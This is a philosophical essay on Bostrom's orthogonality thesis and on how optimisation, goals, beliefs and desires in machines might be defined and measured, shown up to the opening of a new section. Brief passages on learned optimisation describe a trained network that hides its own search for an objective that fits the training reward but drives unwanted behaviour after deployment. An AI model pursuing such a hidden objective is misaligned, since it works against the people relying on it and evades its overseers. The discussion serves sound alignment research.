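# Optimisation without human-like beliefs and desires, and whether such systems can have any goal

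## The question and where it comes from

People usually explain each other's actions by beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire concerns how someone would like them to be. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers of artificial intelligence have not settled whether an intelligent machine would need anything like these two states. Such a machine might be just an optimisation process, which is anything that reliably brings about one of the few possible outcomes that rank high in some ordering, whatever goes on inside it.

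The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, raised the possibility in two sentences of *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents. He suggested that someone might be able to build a cognitive system, or "more neutrally" an optimisation process, of arbitrarily high intelligence whose constitution was "so alien as to contain no clear functional analogues" to human beliefs and desires. A functional analogue is a part that does the same job as a human belief or desire, whatever it is made of. A robot's stored floor plan, for instance, might do the job of a person's belief about where the stairs are. Bostrom added that the suggestion would serve his purpose if builders could make such a system "motivated to pursue any given final goal".

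He gave no example of such a system. The passage is a brief reply to an objection, and its point depends on what he was defending.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out which actions lead to a given end). His definition does not depend on whether the end is worth having. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan very well for the things he does care about, and would then count as highly intelligent. John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, a critical reading of Bostrom's paper, called this "a dubious definitional game" because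 great skill at prediction and planning might itself make such an indifference impossible to maintain.

A system pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals as means to other goals. If a machine has the final goal of making paperclips, getting steel is an instrumental goal. Danaher (2014) observed in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* that Bostrom's later book on the subject never defines "final goal", and took it to mean a goal that everything else the agent does is tailored to achieving. This describes how the agent's behaviour is organised, but leaves open what inside a machine, if anything, makes a goal the machine's own.

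Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. One of these is an extremely intelligent agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By "in principle", Bostrom means that such an agent is logically possible. He warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be very hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

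The words "more or less" cover a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a very complex goal. An intelligent mind that could modify itself and urgently wished to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also allows that an agent may not "have" a set of motivations unless they are functionally integrated with its decision processes, which takes some processing power. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, Lincoln Cannon (2014) replied that such exceptions remove indefinitely large parts of the graph and so, strictly, defeat the thesis. Cannon was still willing to accept a looser version, on which final goals can vary much more than experience with humans and animals suggests.

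The looser version is most of what matters in a debate about very capable machines, because the memory constraint rules out unintelligent agents with elaborate goals, and nobody fears those agents. Danaher raises a better question about the constraint, which is whether some goals might be incompatible with high intelligence if others are incompatible with low intelligence.

### The motivating-belief objection

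One reason to think so comes from a dispute about human motivation. According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and a desire is also needed. Someone who believes rain is coming will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. On this theory, even the belief that an act is good does not motivate a person without some desire. Opponents hold that some beliefs, most often moral ones, can motivate action without a separate desire. The defences of the Humean theory that Bostrom cites include a 1988 paper by David Lewis. According to PhilArchive's summary, Lewis argues that rejecting the theory requires rejecting decision theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice.

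If there are motivating beliefs, the orthogonality thesis faces what Danaher named the motivating-belief objection. His 2012 reconstruction runs, in substance, as follows:

1. Greater intelligence brings more accurate beliefs, moral beliefs among them.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them.
3. Greater intelligence therefore makes an agent likelier to act on accurate moral beliefs.
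4. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals, permit some and require others.
5. Greater intelligence therefore makes it likelier that certain final goals are closed to the agent.

The conclusion is too weak to refute Bostrom because it concerns what is likely, whereas he claims only that nearly every combination is possible. A single highly intelligent agent that wanted only to count grains of sand would be enough for his claim, however rare such agents were. Danaher's 2014 version avoids this problem by supposing that certain true beliefs *necessarily* motivate whoever holds them. If a superintelligent being must acquire those beliefs, it must have some goals and cannot have others. The argument is strongest when combined with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, which a good enough enquirer could discover.

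The thought behind the objection comes easily to people who have never read moral philosophy. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026) reports that people inferred moral competence, and even moral motivation, from a machine's intelligence. These results are evidence of what people expect from intelligent machines, but they don't show that the expectation is right.

A Humean can answer that accurate moral beliefs do not motivate by themselves. Bostrom notes that this answer would support his thesis, but he does not want to depend on it because the Humean theory is disputed. He therefore gives three ways the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false.

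On what Danaher calls the overwhelming-desire defence, beliefs can motivate, but an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them. Danaher doubted that this is possible. He thought that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they supply decisive reasons, which competing desires cannot outweigh. A commenter in the online reading group *Superintelligence 9* objected instead that a motive is strong or weak only relative to other motives. An agent whose desires always win would therefore have beliefs that motivate only weakly, and the commenter concluded that the Humean theory would then be close enough to true that Bostrom might as well have relied on it.

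Bostrom's next reply is that a highly intelligent agent may lack the motivating beliefs. It could be very good at achieving its goals and still be ignorant of morality. In 2012 Danaher found this hard to reconcile with Bostrom's definition of intelligence, because means-ends reasoning surely includes the capacity to form accurate beliefs about the world. By 2014 he thought it the most interesting of the replies and harder to defeat than it looks, because Bostrom can accept that a superintelligence would have many true beliefs and deny only that these must include moral ones. The forum essay *The Domain of Orthogonality* counters that an agent whose plans involve people has to predict what they will do, and cannot do this well without learning the morals that guide them. But an agent can know what people believe about right and wrong without believing it, and the objection Bostrom is answering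 requires an agent that believes it.

The remaining reply, in the passage about the alien constitution, is what Danaher called the no-belief defence. According to this defence, if a system can be highly intelligent without any functional analogues of beliefs or desires, greater intelligence need not mean more accurate beliefs, so the objection does not apply.

This defence is closely related to the reply from moral ignorance. A system with no beliefs has no motivating beliefs, so if Bostrom is right that such a system could be arbitrarily intelligent, high intelligence need not bring motivating beliefs. His claim is much larger than he needed for that result, but it gives him an advantage. Whatever the moral facts turn out to be, he does not have to explain why an excellent enquirer would miss them in particular, as someone who relies on moral ignorance must.

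### Danaher's charge

Danaher accepted that the no-belief defence would refute the objection if it were true, but he saw no argument for it. He wrote that Bostrom's closing sentence, about making the system motivated to pursue any given final goal, "amounts to little more than a restatement of the orthogonality thesis". The thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have more or less any final goal. Bostrom defends it by imagining a peculiar kind of highly intelligent system and then supposing that this system could have any final goal.

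The charge is fair, but limited. Bostrom writes only that the thesis "might" be true in this way, and a possibility that nobody has excluded is some answer to an opponent who claims to have shown that high intelligence *must* rule out certain goals. But saying that the thesis might be true gives nobody a reason to think that such systems are possible. Bostrom also, oddly, calls the system "motivated", a word that normally implies a desire, just after removing everything that resembles one. Perhaps he means only that the system would reliably push the world towards a certain outcome. If he means more, he has reintroduced something that does the job of a desire.

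Bostrom (2014) shortened the passage in *Superintelligence*. Chapter 7 restates the orthogonality thesis and mentions in passing that it does not presuppose the Humean theory, with the three replies moved to an endnote. The endnote replaces "cognitive system" with "agent", keeps "optimization process" as the more neutral term, and drops the sentence that Danaher attacked without adding a new argument. The cut removes the appearance of circularity, but it also removes a condition that the defence needs. Suppose that engineers could build a brilliant machine with no analogues of belief or desire, but that every such machine, because of how it had to work, ended up pursuing the same few outcomes. These machines would fit the endnote's description perfectly but would not support the thesis.

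Danaher was noncommittal about the shorter version. He had "a hard time imagining" an AI without functional analogues of belief or desire, partly because it is unclear what counts as an analogue, but he guessed that such an AI was possible.

The no-belief defence therefore contains two claims, and each needs its own support. The first is that a system without analogues of beliefs and desires can be highly intelligent, by a standard that includes prediction and planning. The second is that such a system could be built for more or less any target, where a target is the set or ranking of outcomes towards which an optimisation process pushes. Evidence for one claim may not support the other. A thermostat can be set to any temperature on its dial, but it has very little capability. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without beliefs or desires of its own, but there is no way to set its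 target.

### Two cleaning robots

Four terms from decision theory and machine learning help distinguish the claims, and a simple invented example can introduce them. A cleaning robot has enough battery to clean one room each evening. Its owner cares more about the kitchen than the hall, but the kitchen door is often shut, and the robot at its dock can detect only whether the kitchen light is on.

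A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes ranked better. A cleaning robot's might assign 3 to a clean kitchen, 1 to a clean hall and 0 if neither gets cleaned. A *world model* is stored information that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. The robot's might record that the kitchen door is open on 90% of evenings when the light is on and on 10% when it is off, and that the hall is always open. The robot can then multiply each room's utility by the probability that the room is open, and compare the resulting expected utilities. When the light is on, the kitchen's expected utility is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the hall's is 1, so the robot heads for the kitchen. When the light is off, the kitchen's expected utility is only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the robot sweeps the hall.

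A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation the system can meet. The robot's calculations give a policy of two lines: if the light is on, go to the kitchen; if it is off, go to the hall. Another robot could contain only those two lines. Its maker might have produced them by training. The robot tries rooms at random, and a training program responds to its actions with a number called a *reward* (3 for cleaning the kitchen, 1 for the hall). The program then adjusts the policy in whatever way increases the reward. After training, the maker can delete the program, and the robot will behave exactly as before, with no record of the reward inside it.

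Both robots clean the same room on any given evening. The calculating robot's world model works roughly like a belief and its utility function roughly like a desire, and the owner can change either without changing the other. If she swaps the 3 and the 1, the robot will sweep the hall every evening, but its information about the door will be as accurate as before. The two-line robot has no separate part for either role, so its maker has to write new lines or train it again to change its target.

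A machine this small is easy to build without separate analogues of belief and desire, and its maker can give it any target. Bostrom's suggestion requires something similar at arbitrarily high intelligence and for nearly any goal, but a table with a line for every situation soon becomes impossibly long.

Writing down a utility function for the two-line robot would not settle whether it has a goal either, because someone can always do that. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, a longer defence of the orthogonality thesis, points out that any agent making a finite number of decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function. For the robot, the function could give 1 when it follows its two lines and 0 when it does not. A similar function would fit a robot that drove into the wall every evening.

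## What an optimisation process is and how optimisation is measured

Several years before Bostrom's paper, writers on advanced AI were already using the phrase he called more neutral. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) discussed what an extremely capable machine should do for humanity. In a "Misleading terminology alert" near the start, he wrote that he would keep calling the machine an artificial intelligence or a superintelligence, although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He used "Friendly" to mean that a machine serves human interests.

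Zack_M_Davis, Grognor and greenrd note in *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, that the term "artificial intelligence" can make people think of something human. Every highly intelligent being that anyone has met is a person, so a listener may expect an intelligent machine to get bored or to feel bad about hurting someone. They add that a machine with no human traits and no sentience could still change the future drastically and in precise ways.

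The newer phrase also covers things that few people would call intelligent. Natural selection acts on enormous numbers of gene combinations, and the few that replicate well persist. A person planning a journey rejects most of the routes she could take. *Really Powerful Optimization Process* also links to Nick Hay's *The Stamp Collecting Device*, about an imagined machine that steers events towards a larger stamp collection. These three processes have almost nothing in common internally, but each reliably produces outcomes that would hardly ever happen by chance. The description only approximately fits natural selection and people, since neither follows a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes.

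### Counting outcomes

To describe what it is like to regard something as intelligent, Yudkowsky gave the example of a visitor to a strange city whose friend is driving her to the airport. She may have no idea which way he will turn at the next junction and still be nearly sure where the car will end up. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he turned this idea into a number, which requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. The number is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached. It is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves that share.

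For example, a board of 20 on/off switches has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings. Suppose one setting is the target and the others rank higher the more switches they have in common with it. One setting matches the target in all 20 places, 20 settings have one switch wrong, and 190 have two wrong. So 211 settings match in at least 18 places, and reaching one with exactly 18 matches counts as −log₂(211 / 1,048,576), or about 12.3, bits of optimisation.

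| Switches that match the target | Settings at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 bits |
| 19 | 21 | 15.6 bits |
| 18 | 211 | 12.3 bits |
| 10 | 616,666 | 0.8 bits |
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 0 bits |

The figures are the same for any other target. If the target is an alternating pattern instead of all switches on, there are still 190 ways to get two switches wrong, one for each pair of switches. The score therefore depends on how narrow a target somebody hit, and we can't use it to work out what the target was. A board with every switch on scores 20 bits if the target was all on, and 0 bits if it was all off.

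Yudkowsky interpreted the score as a measure of how surprising a result this good would be without an optimiser. A perfect match on the board is as surprising as 20 heads in a row from a fair coin. He concluded that a highly optimised result is strong evidence for an optimiser. A commenter objected that the evidence also depends on what an optimiser would have done. If any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. This objection seems right, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether an optimiser was at work.

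Yudkowsky also argued that talk of optimisation is useful only when an observer can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. If a coin always lands heads, there is no need to say that it wants to, because "the coin always comes up heads" is already a full description. He acknowledged that this depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as people predict a clock, without needing to mention the human's aims.

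### Systems that return to a target

Yudkowsky's measure scores an outcome, but one good outcome does not show that the process would produce it again. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system by what it does repeatedly. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of states from a much wider range of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

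A ball in a valley meets the definition. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and if someone kicks it part of the way up, it rolls back. A hard enough kick sends it over the ridge, outside the range from which it returns.

A tree also meets the definition, and it copes with many more kinds of disturbance. A seed can land in various soils and grow into a mature tree. If a gardener cuts off a branch, other branches fill the gap, and if a building goes up on one side, the tree grows towards the remaining light. The tree doesn't need an internal representation of its final shape to do this.

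A satellite in orbit does not meet the definition, although its path may be more regular than anything the tree does, because it does not tend to return to its orbit when disturbed. If debris knocks it into a slightly different orbit, it stays in the new one, apart from any drag from thin air, which would lower it. If engineers added thrusters and a program that corrected its course, the satellite would qualify.

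*Order-theoretic optimization*, an undated wiki page, defines optimisation as a system's state moving up some ordering over time. It accepts a ball rolling into a valley as a case and stresses that the ball feels nothing. It also allows for an optimising system that contains no optimiser; in this example, no part of the valley can be singled out as doing the optimising. Bostrom had a highly intelligent system in mind, but the term "optimisation process" implies little by itself.

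### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan hoped for a definition of optimisation that would let people detect an optimiser by inspecting a program before running it. A neural network trained to control something might, without the programmer knowing, carry out its own search for actions that score well by some standard. That standard might closely match the reward during training but lead to unwanted behaviour afterwards.

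He argued that a family of definitions, including Yudkowsky's, could not do this. On these definitions, a system optimises some quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle cap would then be an optimiser, because it keeps water in the bottle that would probably evaporate or spill if the cap were missing or had a hole in it. But a cap is just a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimising.

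Filan, who credited the example to Abram Demski, conceded that it was not very compelling, because Yudkowsky could answer, as with the coin, that "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than anything about optimising. Filan was uneasy with this answer, because a system that optimises badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its code, is surely still an optimiser.

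His stronger example was his liver. It is hard to describe simply, and without it he would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. It therefore optimises his bank balance under the definitions he was criticising. It is more natural to call it an organ that removes toxins and makes proteins, and that affects his income by keeping him alive.

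Several readers tried to repair the definition. One suggested that the cap and the liver are "downstream" of real optimisers, because a designer and evolution gave them their useful shapes. Filan answered that, by this test, the earth's crust would be downstream of an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would keep itself on the bottle whatever anyone tried. An ordinary cap works in far fewer circumstances, so perhaps a real optimiser is one that succeeds in many, including hostile ones. That is close to Flint's idea, but it needs a way to count circumstances, since a boulder stays where it is in more conditions than most people could.

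A third reader proposed that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of acting on it, and choose between them based on what it senses, so that some quantity tends to rise. The cap doesn't qualify because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver responds to the state of the blood but not to the state of a bank account, so under this definition it doesn't optimise the bank account.

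This last reply handles both examples well, and Flint's definition gives the same results. Spilled water does not return to a capped bottle. If money disappears from Filan's account, his liver carries on as before, while Filan may look for extra work. In both cases the test is whether anything corrects an error in the amount of water or money. The liver can still count as an optimiser of blood chemistry, and Filan accepted that it "sort of" optimises parts of his digestion.

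A more radical reply was that optimisers exist only in the minds of observers. Its example was bubbles in boiling water, which grow, split, merge and move towards lower pressure, and might pass for living things if the physics were less familiar. On this view, people describe something as optimising when they do not understand how it works. Filan answered that he could understand a program for choosing the best of several options down to its physical parts, and it would still seem to him to be optimising. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found the definition he wanted, based on a system's inner workings.

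He also found a counterexample in the opposite direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a man is playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or plays badly. Removing the man would make his side more likely to win, so the definitions Filan had criticised imply that the man is not optimising for a win. Filan thought Flint's definition handles this case correctly, at least if the opponent is weak enough. A commenter replied that if the man cared only about his side winning, failing to let the master play *would* be a shortcoming, and that he may have a different goal, such as winning by himself. The case is difficult because the man does not know about the master, and a test based only on results doesn't account for what he knows.

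### Selection and control

Some of the confusion comes from using "optimisation" for two activities, which Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) calls selection and control. Selection means trying candidates and keeping the best. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, a computer method that generates a possible solution, evaluates it, tries another, and outputs one after many rounds. Poor candidates along the way do no harm because only the final output matters.

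A control process acts in the world and gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers using signals from its sensors, but it cannot return to the launcher and try another path if it misses. Each turn also affects which turns are possible later.

The switch board can illustrate both selection and control. A program that can test settings on a copy of the board and then submit the best one is selecting. If the switches open valves in a working factory and there is no copy to test on, the operator has to control, because each flip has consequences before the next one.

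Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it plays one real game in which every move counts, but it picks each move by searching through many possible continuations. Demski thought that the best known way to build a very powerful controller was to put a search inside it. The calculating cleaning robot is a small example, since it compares the kitchen and the hall in its world model before it sets off. The two-line robot controls without selecting, although its training was a selection process that ended before it started work.

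*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an influential paper on trained systems that do their own optimising, used "optimiser" only for systems "internally searching through a search space" for options that score well on an objective stored inside them. This definition excludes bottle caps, as intended. Demski pointed out that it also excludes plants, which reach complicated ends in complicated surroundings with no apparent stored target. It may also exclude guided missiles, if they steer by fixed formulas and do not search. He warned that a system that steers by fixed formulas might push powerfully towards a bad outcome without ever planning to deceive anyone.

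Demski did not claim that his division between selection and control was exact. He considered defining selection as "offline" work, where only the end result counts, and control as "online" work, where every step counts. Natural selection does not fit this definition. He regarded it as a clear case of selection, but it takes place in the world and every step in it is real. He also considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system, and ended by saying he was still somewhat confused.

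Yudkowsky's measure works best for selection, although the boundary between selection and control is not exact. In a selection process, an observer can usually inspect the candidates and the scoring rule, and can compare the winner with a candidate picked at random. A controller follows only one path, so the observer has to decide which other paths were possible and how likely each was.

### How neutral the term is

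Bostrom was right that the term "optimisation process" is neutral about what goes on inside. A perfect match on the switch board scores 20 bits whether a person, a program or a long run of mutation and selection produced it, and whether or not anything was conscious. But calling something an optimisation process in his sense assumes that it has a target. A machine that only answers questions might be excellent at prediction, and so have much of what Bostrom means by intelligence, without pushing the world towards any particular state.

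Anyone who applies the term must also specify an ordering of outcomes. Every setting of the switch board ranks first in some ordering, so someone who chooses the ordering after seeing the result can score it at 20 bits. The same problem arises with the robot that drives into the wall every evening, which maximises a utility function made up to fit that behaviour. Yudkowsky proposed accepting a claimed preference only if it shortens the total description of what happens. This test is part of the question of when a machine has a goal.

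The baseline, meaning the odds of each outcome without any optimising, matters just as much. The figures for the board assume all settings are equally likely. Suppose instead that old springs push each switch on 90% of the time. All 20 will then be on about 12% of the time with nobody touching them, so that result counts as only about 3 bits of optimisation. All 20 off would count as about 66 bits.

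When quantities vary continuously, there may be no obvious way to count outcomes. Suppose a machine makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres, and the target is a side of at most 1 metre. Measured by length, the target covers half of the range, so hitting it counts as 1 bit of optimisation. Measured by volume, the target covers 1 cubic metre out of 8, so hitting it counts as 3 bits. Flint's definition has the same problem, because it requires a "small" set of states and a "wide" range of starting points.

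*Meaning & Agency* (2023) uses the drive to the airport to raise a deeper problem. To score the driver, the visitor must compare his route with one on which he turns at random. But she believes that he is taking her to the airport and would get there by any of several routes. To construct the random baseline, she has to ignore his aim while keeping everything else she knows about the city, so she must already have identified him as having an aim. The measure can therefore be used to check a suspected optimiser, but it is a poor way of finding one.

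One defence is that Yudkowsky offered a measure of optimisation, not a definition. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of attempts to quantify optimisation, compared it with length: objects have lengths, but nobody defines an object as a thing with a length. Another commenter objected that length, unlike Yudkowsky's measure, does not depend on what the person measuring expects. On this view, working out the right baseline is "the entire problem", because it means working out what makes some results harder to get than others.

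The measure also leaves out the resources used. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed that it doesn't count the number of trials. Someone who finds the target setting by testing the switches for a month scores the same 20 bits as someone who copies it from a card. Another reader asked how to distinguish optimisation power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely things. Pressing a button that produces the best possible world also scores vastly higher than pressing the button next to it that produces a taco, though both take the same effort.

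Yudkowsky treated effort separately from the amount of optimisation. Winning a game of chess might be hard for a person and trivial for a mind that could write a chess program in a moment. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, did their work once, while the program had to search afresh in every game. Yudkowsky included resources in his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". By that definition, an intelligent process must achieve a large number of bits of optimisation using few resources, and do so in many different fields. Natural selection has achieved a great many bits, but very slowly.

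### Attempts to repair the measure

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, which causes trouble when one outcome is much better than another. For example, three outcomes might have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and be equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3, while a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2. Yet the gamble scores higher on Yudkowsky's measure, with an average of 0.79 bits compared with 0.58 bits for the safe action.

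*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to include utilities in the measure. Yudkowsky's formula uses the share of *outcomes* that are at least as good as the one reached. This version uses the share of default *expected utility* that comes from those outcomes, with each utility measured from that of the worst outcome. The result depends too much on what the worst outcome is. In the example, reaching the middle outcome scores 0 bits. If we add to the list a catastrophe with a utility of minus a million and no chance of happening, the score rises to about 0.58 bits.

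A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), set out six conditions that a good measure might meet. The score should change smoothly. It should stay the same when all the utilities are multiplied by a positive number or when a constant is added to them, because neither changes what an agent prefers. It should be zero for an action that leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher for actions with higher expected utility. The score for a random choice between two actions should be the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

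The post then proves that the only kind of measure that meets all six is expected utility, measured from the baseline in some chosen unit. This will disappoint anyone who hoped that optimisation was a distinct quantity, like information, which Claude Shannon found a way to measure in bits. A clever choice of unit might still produce something interesting.

One reader also questioned the condition that a better result should always score higher, since getting away with an armed robbery may take more skill than finding a menial job, even if the job pays more. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation should earn credit. The example suggests that people want the measure to reflect both how hard a result is to achieve and how good it is, though a harder result is not always a better one.

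Going back to bare orderings avoids the disputes about utility, but *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that an ordering gives no way to add up how well a system did at different times. An analyst can use the system's worst moment or its median one, but which to use is another arbitrary choice. *Order-theoretic optimization* accepts that an ordering shows whether a system is moving up it, but that comparing the strength of two systems usually takes more information, such as probabilities or utilities.

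*Optimisation Measures* presents a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that keeps the utilities but gives up the condition about averages. It first defines an action's disturbance as how far the action shifts the probabilities of outcomes from the baseline, for better or worse. An action then gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. With a matching rule for actions that make things worse, the proposal meets the other five conditions.

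The post measures disturbance by KL divergence, a standard formula for how much two sets of probabilities differ. The result depends on which set comes first. In the order the post uses, hitting the exact target on the switch board with certainty is an infinite disturbance, because every other setting has gone from possible to impossible. In the reverse order it is 20 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's figure. Both calculations require someone to choose the baseline probabilities.

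## When a machine counts as having beliefs, desires or a goal

Whether a machine contains functional analogues of beliefs and desires depends on what job beliefs and desires do. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains how their jobs differ with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper can use a grocery list to remind herself what to buy or to record what she has bought, and the list could be word for word the same in both cases. If the list and the contents of her bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a reminder, and in the list when it is a record.

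Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief is like the record, because it should change to match the world. A desire is like the reminder, because a person who has one tries to change the world to match it. Neither description mentions brains or feelings, so both can apply to a part of a machine.

### Three tests

Direction of fit suggests some tests. A part that works as a belief should change when the machine receives evidence that the world has changed. A part that works as a desire should persist when the world fails to match it and keep influencing what the machine does, just as someone caught in the rain still wants to be dry. A desire need not be fulfilled to count as one. Millikan suggests that most desires may never be fulfilled, and that some, such as the desire to square the circle, cannot be.

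The remaining test is based on how beliefs and desires combine. The belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet does not by itself determine what anyone should do. It is useful to someone who wants to keep dry, and also to someone wondering whether Susan has returned the umbrella. So a store of information that functions as a belief should be able to serve many goals.

The calculating cleaning robot passes all three tests if it also counts how often it finds the kitchen door open and corrects its figures. The utility it assigns to a clean kitchen stays at 3 through a week of shut doors, and its owner could use the same figures about the door for another job, such as delivering parcels to the kitchen. The two-line robot does much worse. If the door starts being shut whenever the light is on, the line that sends the robot to the kitchen will not change, and nobody could use that line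 to get information about the door for deliveries. The line does persist when the robot fails, but it specifies only a movement and doesn't record that the movement was for getting the kitchen clean.

A thermostat comes surprisingly close to counting as having beliefs and desires. Its reading follows the temperature of the room. Its dial stays at 20 degrees however cold the room gets, and the heater keeps running. The thermostat can use the same reading if the owner turns the dial to 18. But it uses the reading only to switch a heater, so it has at most a faint analogue of a belief. Cases like this are probably why Bostrom wrote of no *clear* analogues rather than none at all.

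Ward (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which a desire-like state represents an outcome only if it helps to bring the outcome about in a way that is not tied to any particular behaviour. This would explain how a system reaches the same outcome when conditions vary. The thermostat's dial seems to fail this standard because it can only switch the heater on or off. It might pass in a house where the same setting could also close the windows or lower the blinds. Ward concludes that people should attribute desire-like representations much more sparingly.

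### States that do both jobs

When the two-line robot detects that the kitchen light is on, the signal sends it straight to the kitchen. The signal is a little like a belief, because it is a good guide only if the kitchen is probably open, and a little like a desire, because it directs the robot there. Philosophers who write about moral motivation call a single mental state with both roles a "besire". Millikan calls representations of this kind "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

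Millikan's simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call means both that there is food here now and that the chicks should come and eat. A chick that hears it walks over without forming a belief about the food, finding a desire to eat, and working out what to do. Millikan argues that such representations are more primitive than beliefs or desires, because an animal can't use a pure description or a pure instruction unless it has some ability to combine facts with goals and reason from both.

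The sharing test helps classify harder cases. Millikan cites evidence that a bee has a map of its surroundings in its head and marks the position of nectar on it after watching another bee's dance. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar, Millikan counts the mark as pushmi-pullyu too, even though it sounds like a belief. She thinks people also have such representations. A chair who announces "The meeting is adjourned" both describes the meeting and ends it, and an intention guides a person's actions while giving her information about her future that she can plan around.

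A machine could therefore have no beliefs or desires, strictly speaking, and still have many states that work partly as a belief and partly as a desire. It is not obvious that such a machine would help Bostrom. The objection he was answering assumes that some true moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, and a state that both represents a moral fact and moves its holder to act would fit that description. To escape the objection, the machine would have to lack any state that represents moral facts, whether or not the state is a pure belief. The two-line robot meets this condition because its signals are about a light and a door.

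Philosophers also disagree about how special these states are. Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by its biological function. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if these theories accept pushmi-pullyu states in simple creatures, they imply that *every* representation is pushmi-pullyu. Human beliefs would then have a directive side too, and a machine without separate beliefs and desires would be less alien than Bostrom supposed. One could also take this result as a reason to reject the theories. The hen's call seems to be a single state that both describes and directs, whichever theory of representation is right.

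### Dennett's intentional stance

All of this assumes that beliefs and desires are states inside a system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead started from how an observer predicts what a system will do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe two of his strategies. In the physical stance, the observer predicts a system from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. The physical stance is better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws give its parabolic path directly, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the parabola.

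The intentional stance can work very well for a machine that does no planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network can play at a high level even without the full program's search through future moves. Describing it as a mechanism takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes only a few words.

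*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dennett's view that an observer is justified in attributing mental states to a system when they are useful for predicting its behaviour. If having beliefs and desires requires nothing more, the no-belief defence has almost no force. Bostrom's imagined system pursues a final goal and is excellent at prediction and planning. Anyone who knew the goal could predict the system's behaviour by asking what a well-informed agent with that goal would do, so the system would have beliefs and desires, however strange its construction.

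A process can push towards an outcome without giving us reason to take the intentional stance towards it. Biologists, for example, can predict that bacteria will become resistant to an antibiotic without attributing any knowledge to natural selection. The comparison with Bostrom's system is limited, though, because his system has to be very good at planning and natural selection does not plan.

The defence is a much stronger claim if beliefs and desires have to be internal representations. A trained network might then make excellent choices even though no part of it passed the three tests. Bostrom's wording fits this reading better, because he wrote about what the system's constitution would "contain". On this reading, the defence could also turn out to be false, because researchers could examine the most capable machines and find that every one has a store of facts and a separate store of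 aims.

### Goals as the correction of errors

Suppose a machine has no desires, in the sense that requires internal representations. Bostrom would still attribute a final goal to it, so something other than such desires must give it one. There are at least four accounts of what this might be, and they differ on whether a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal.

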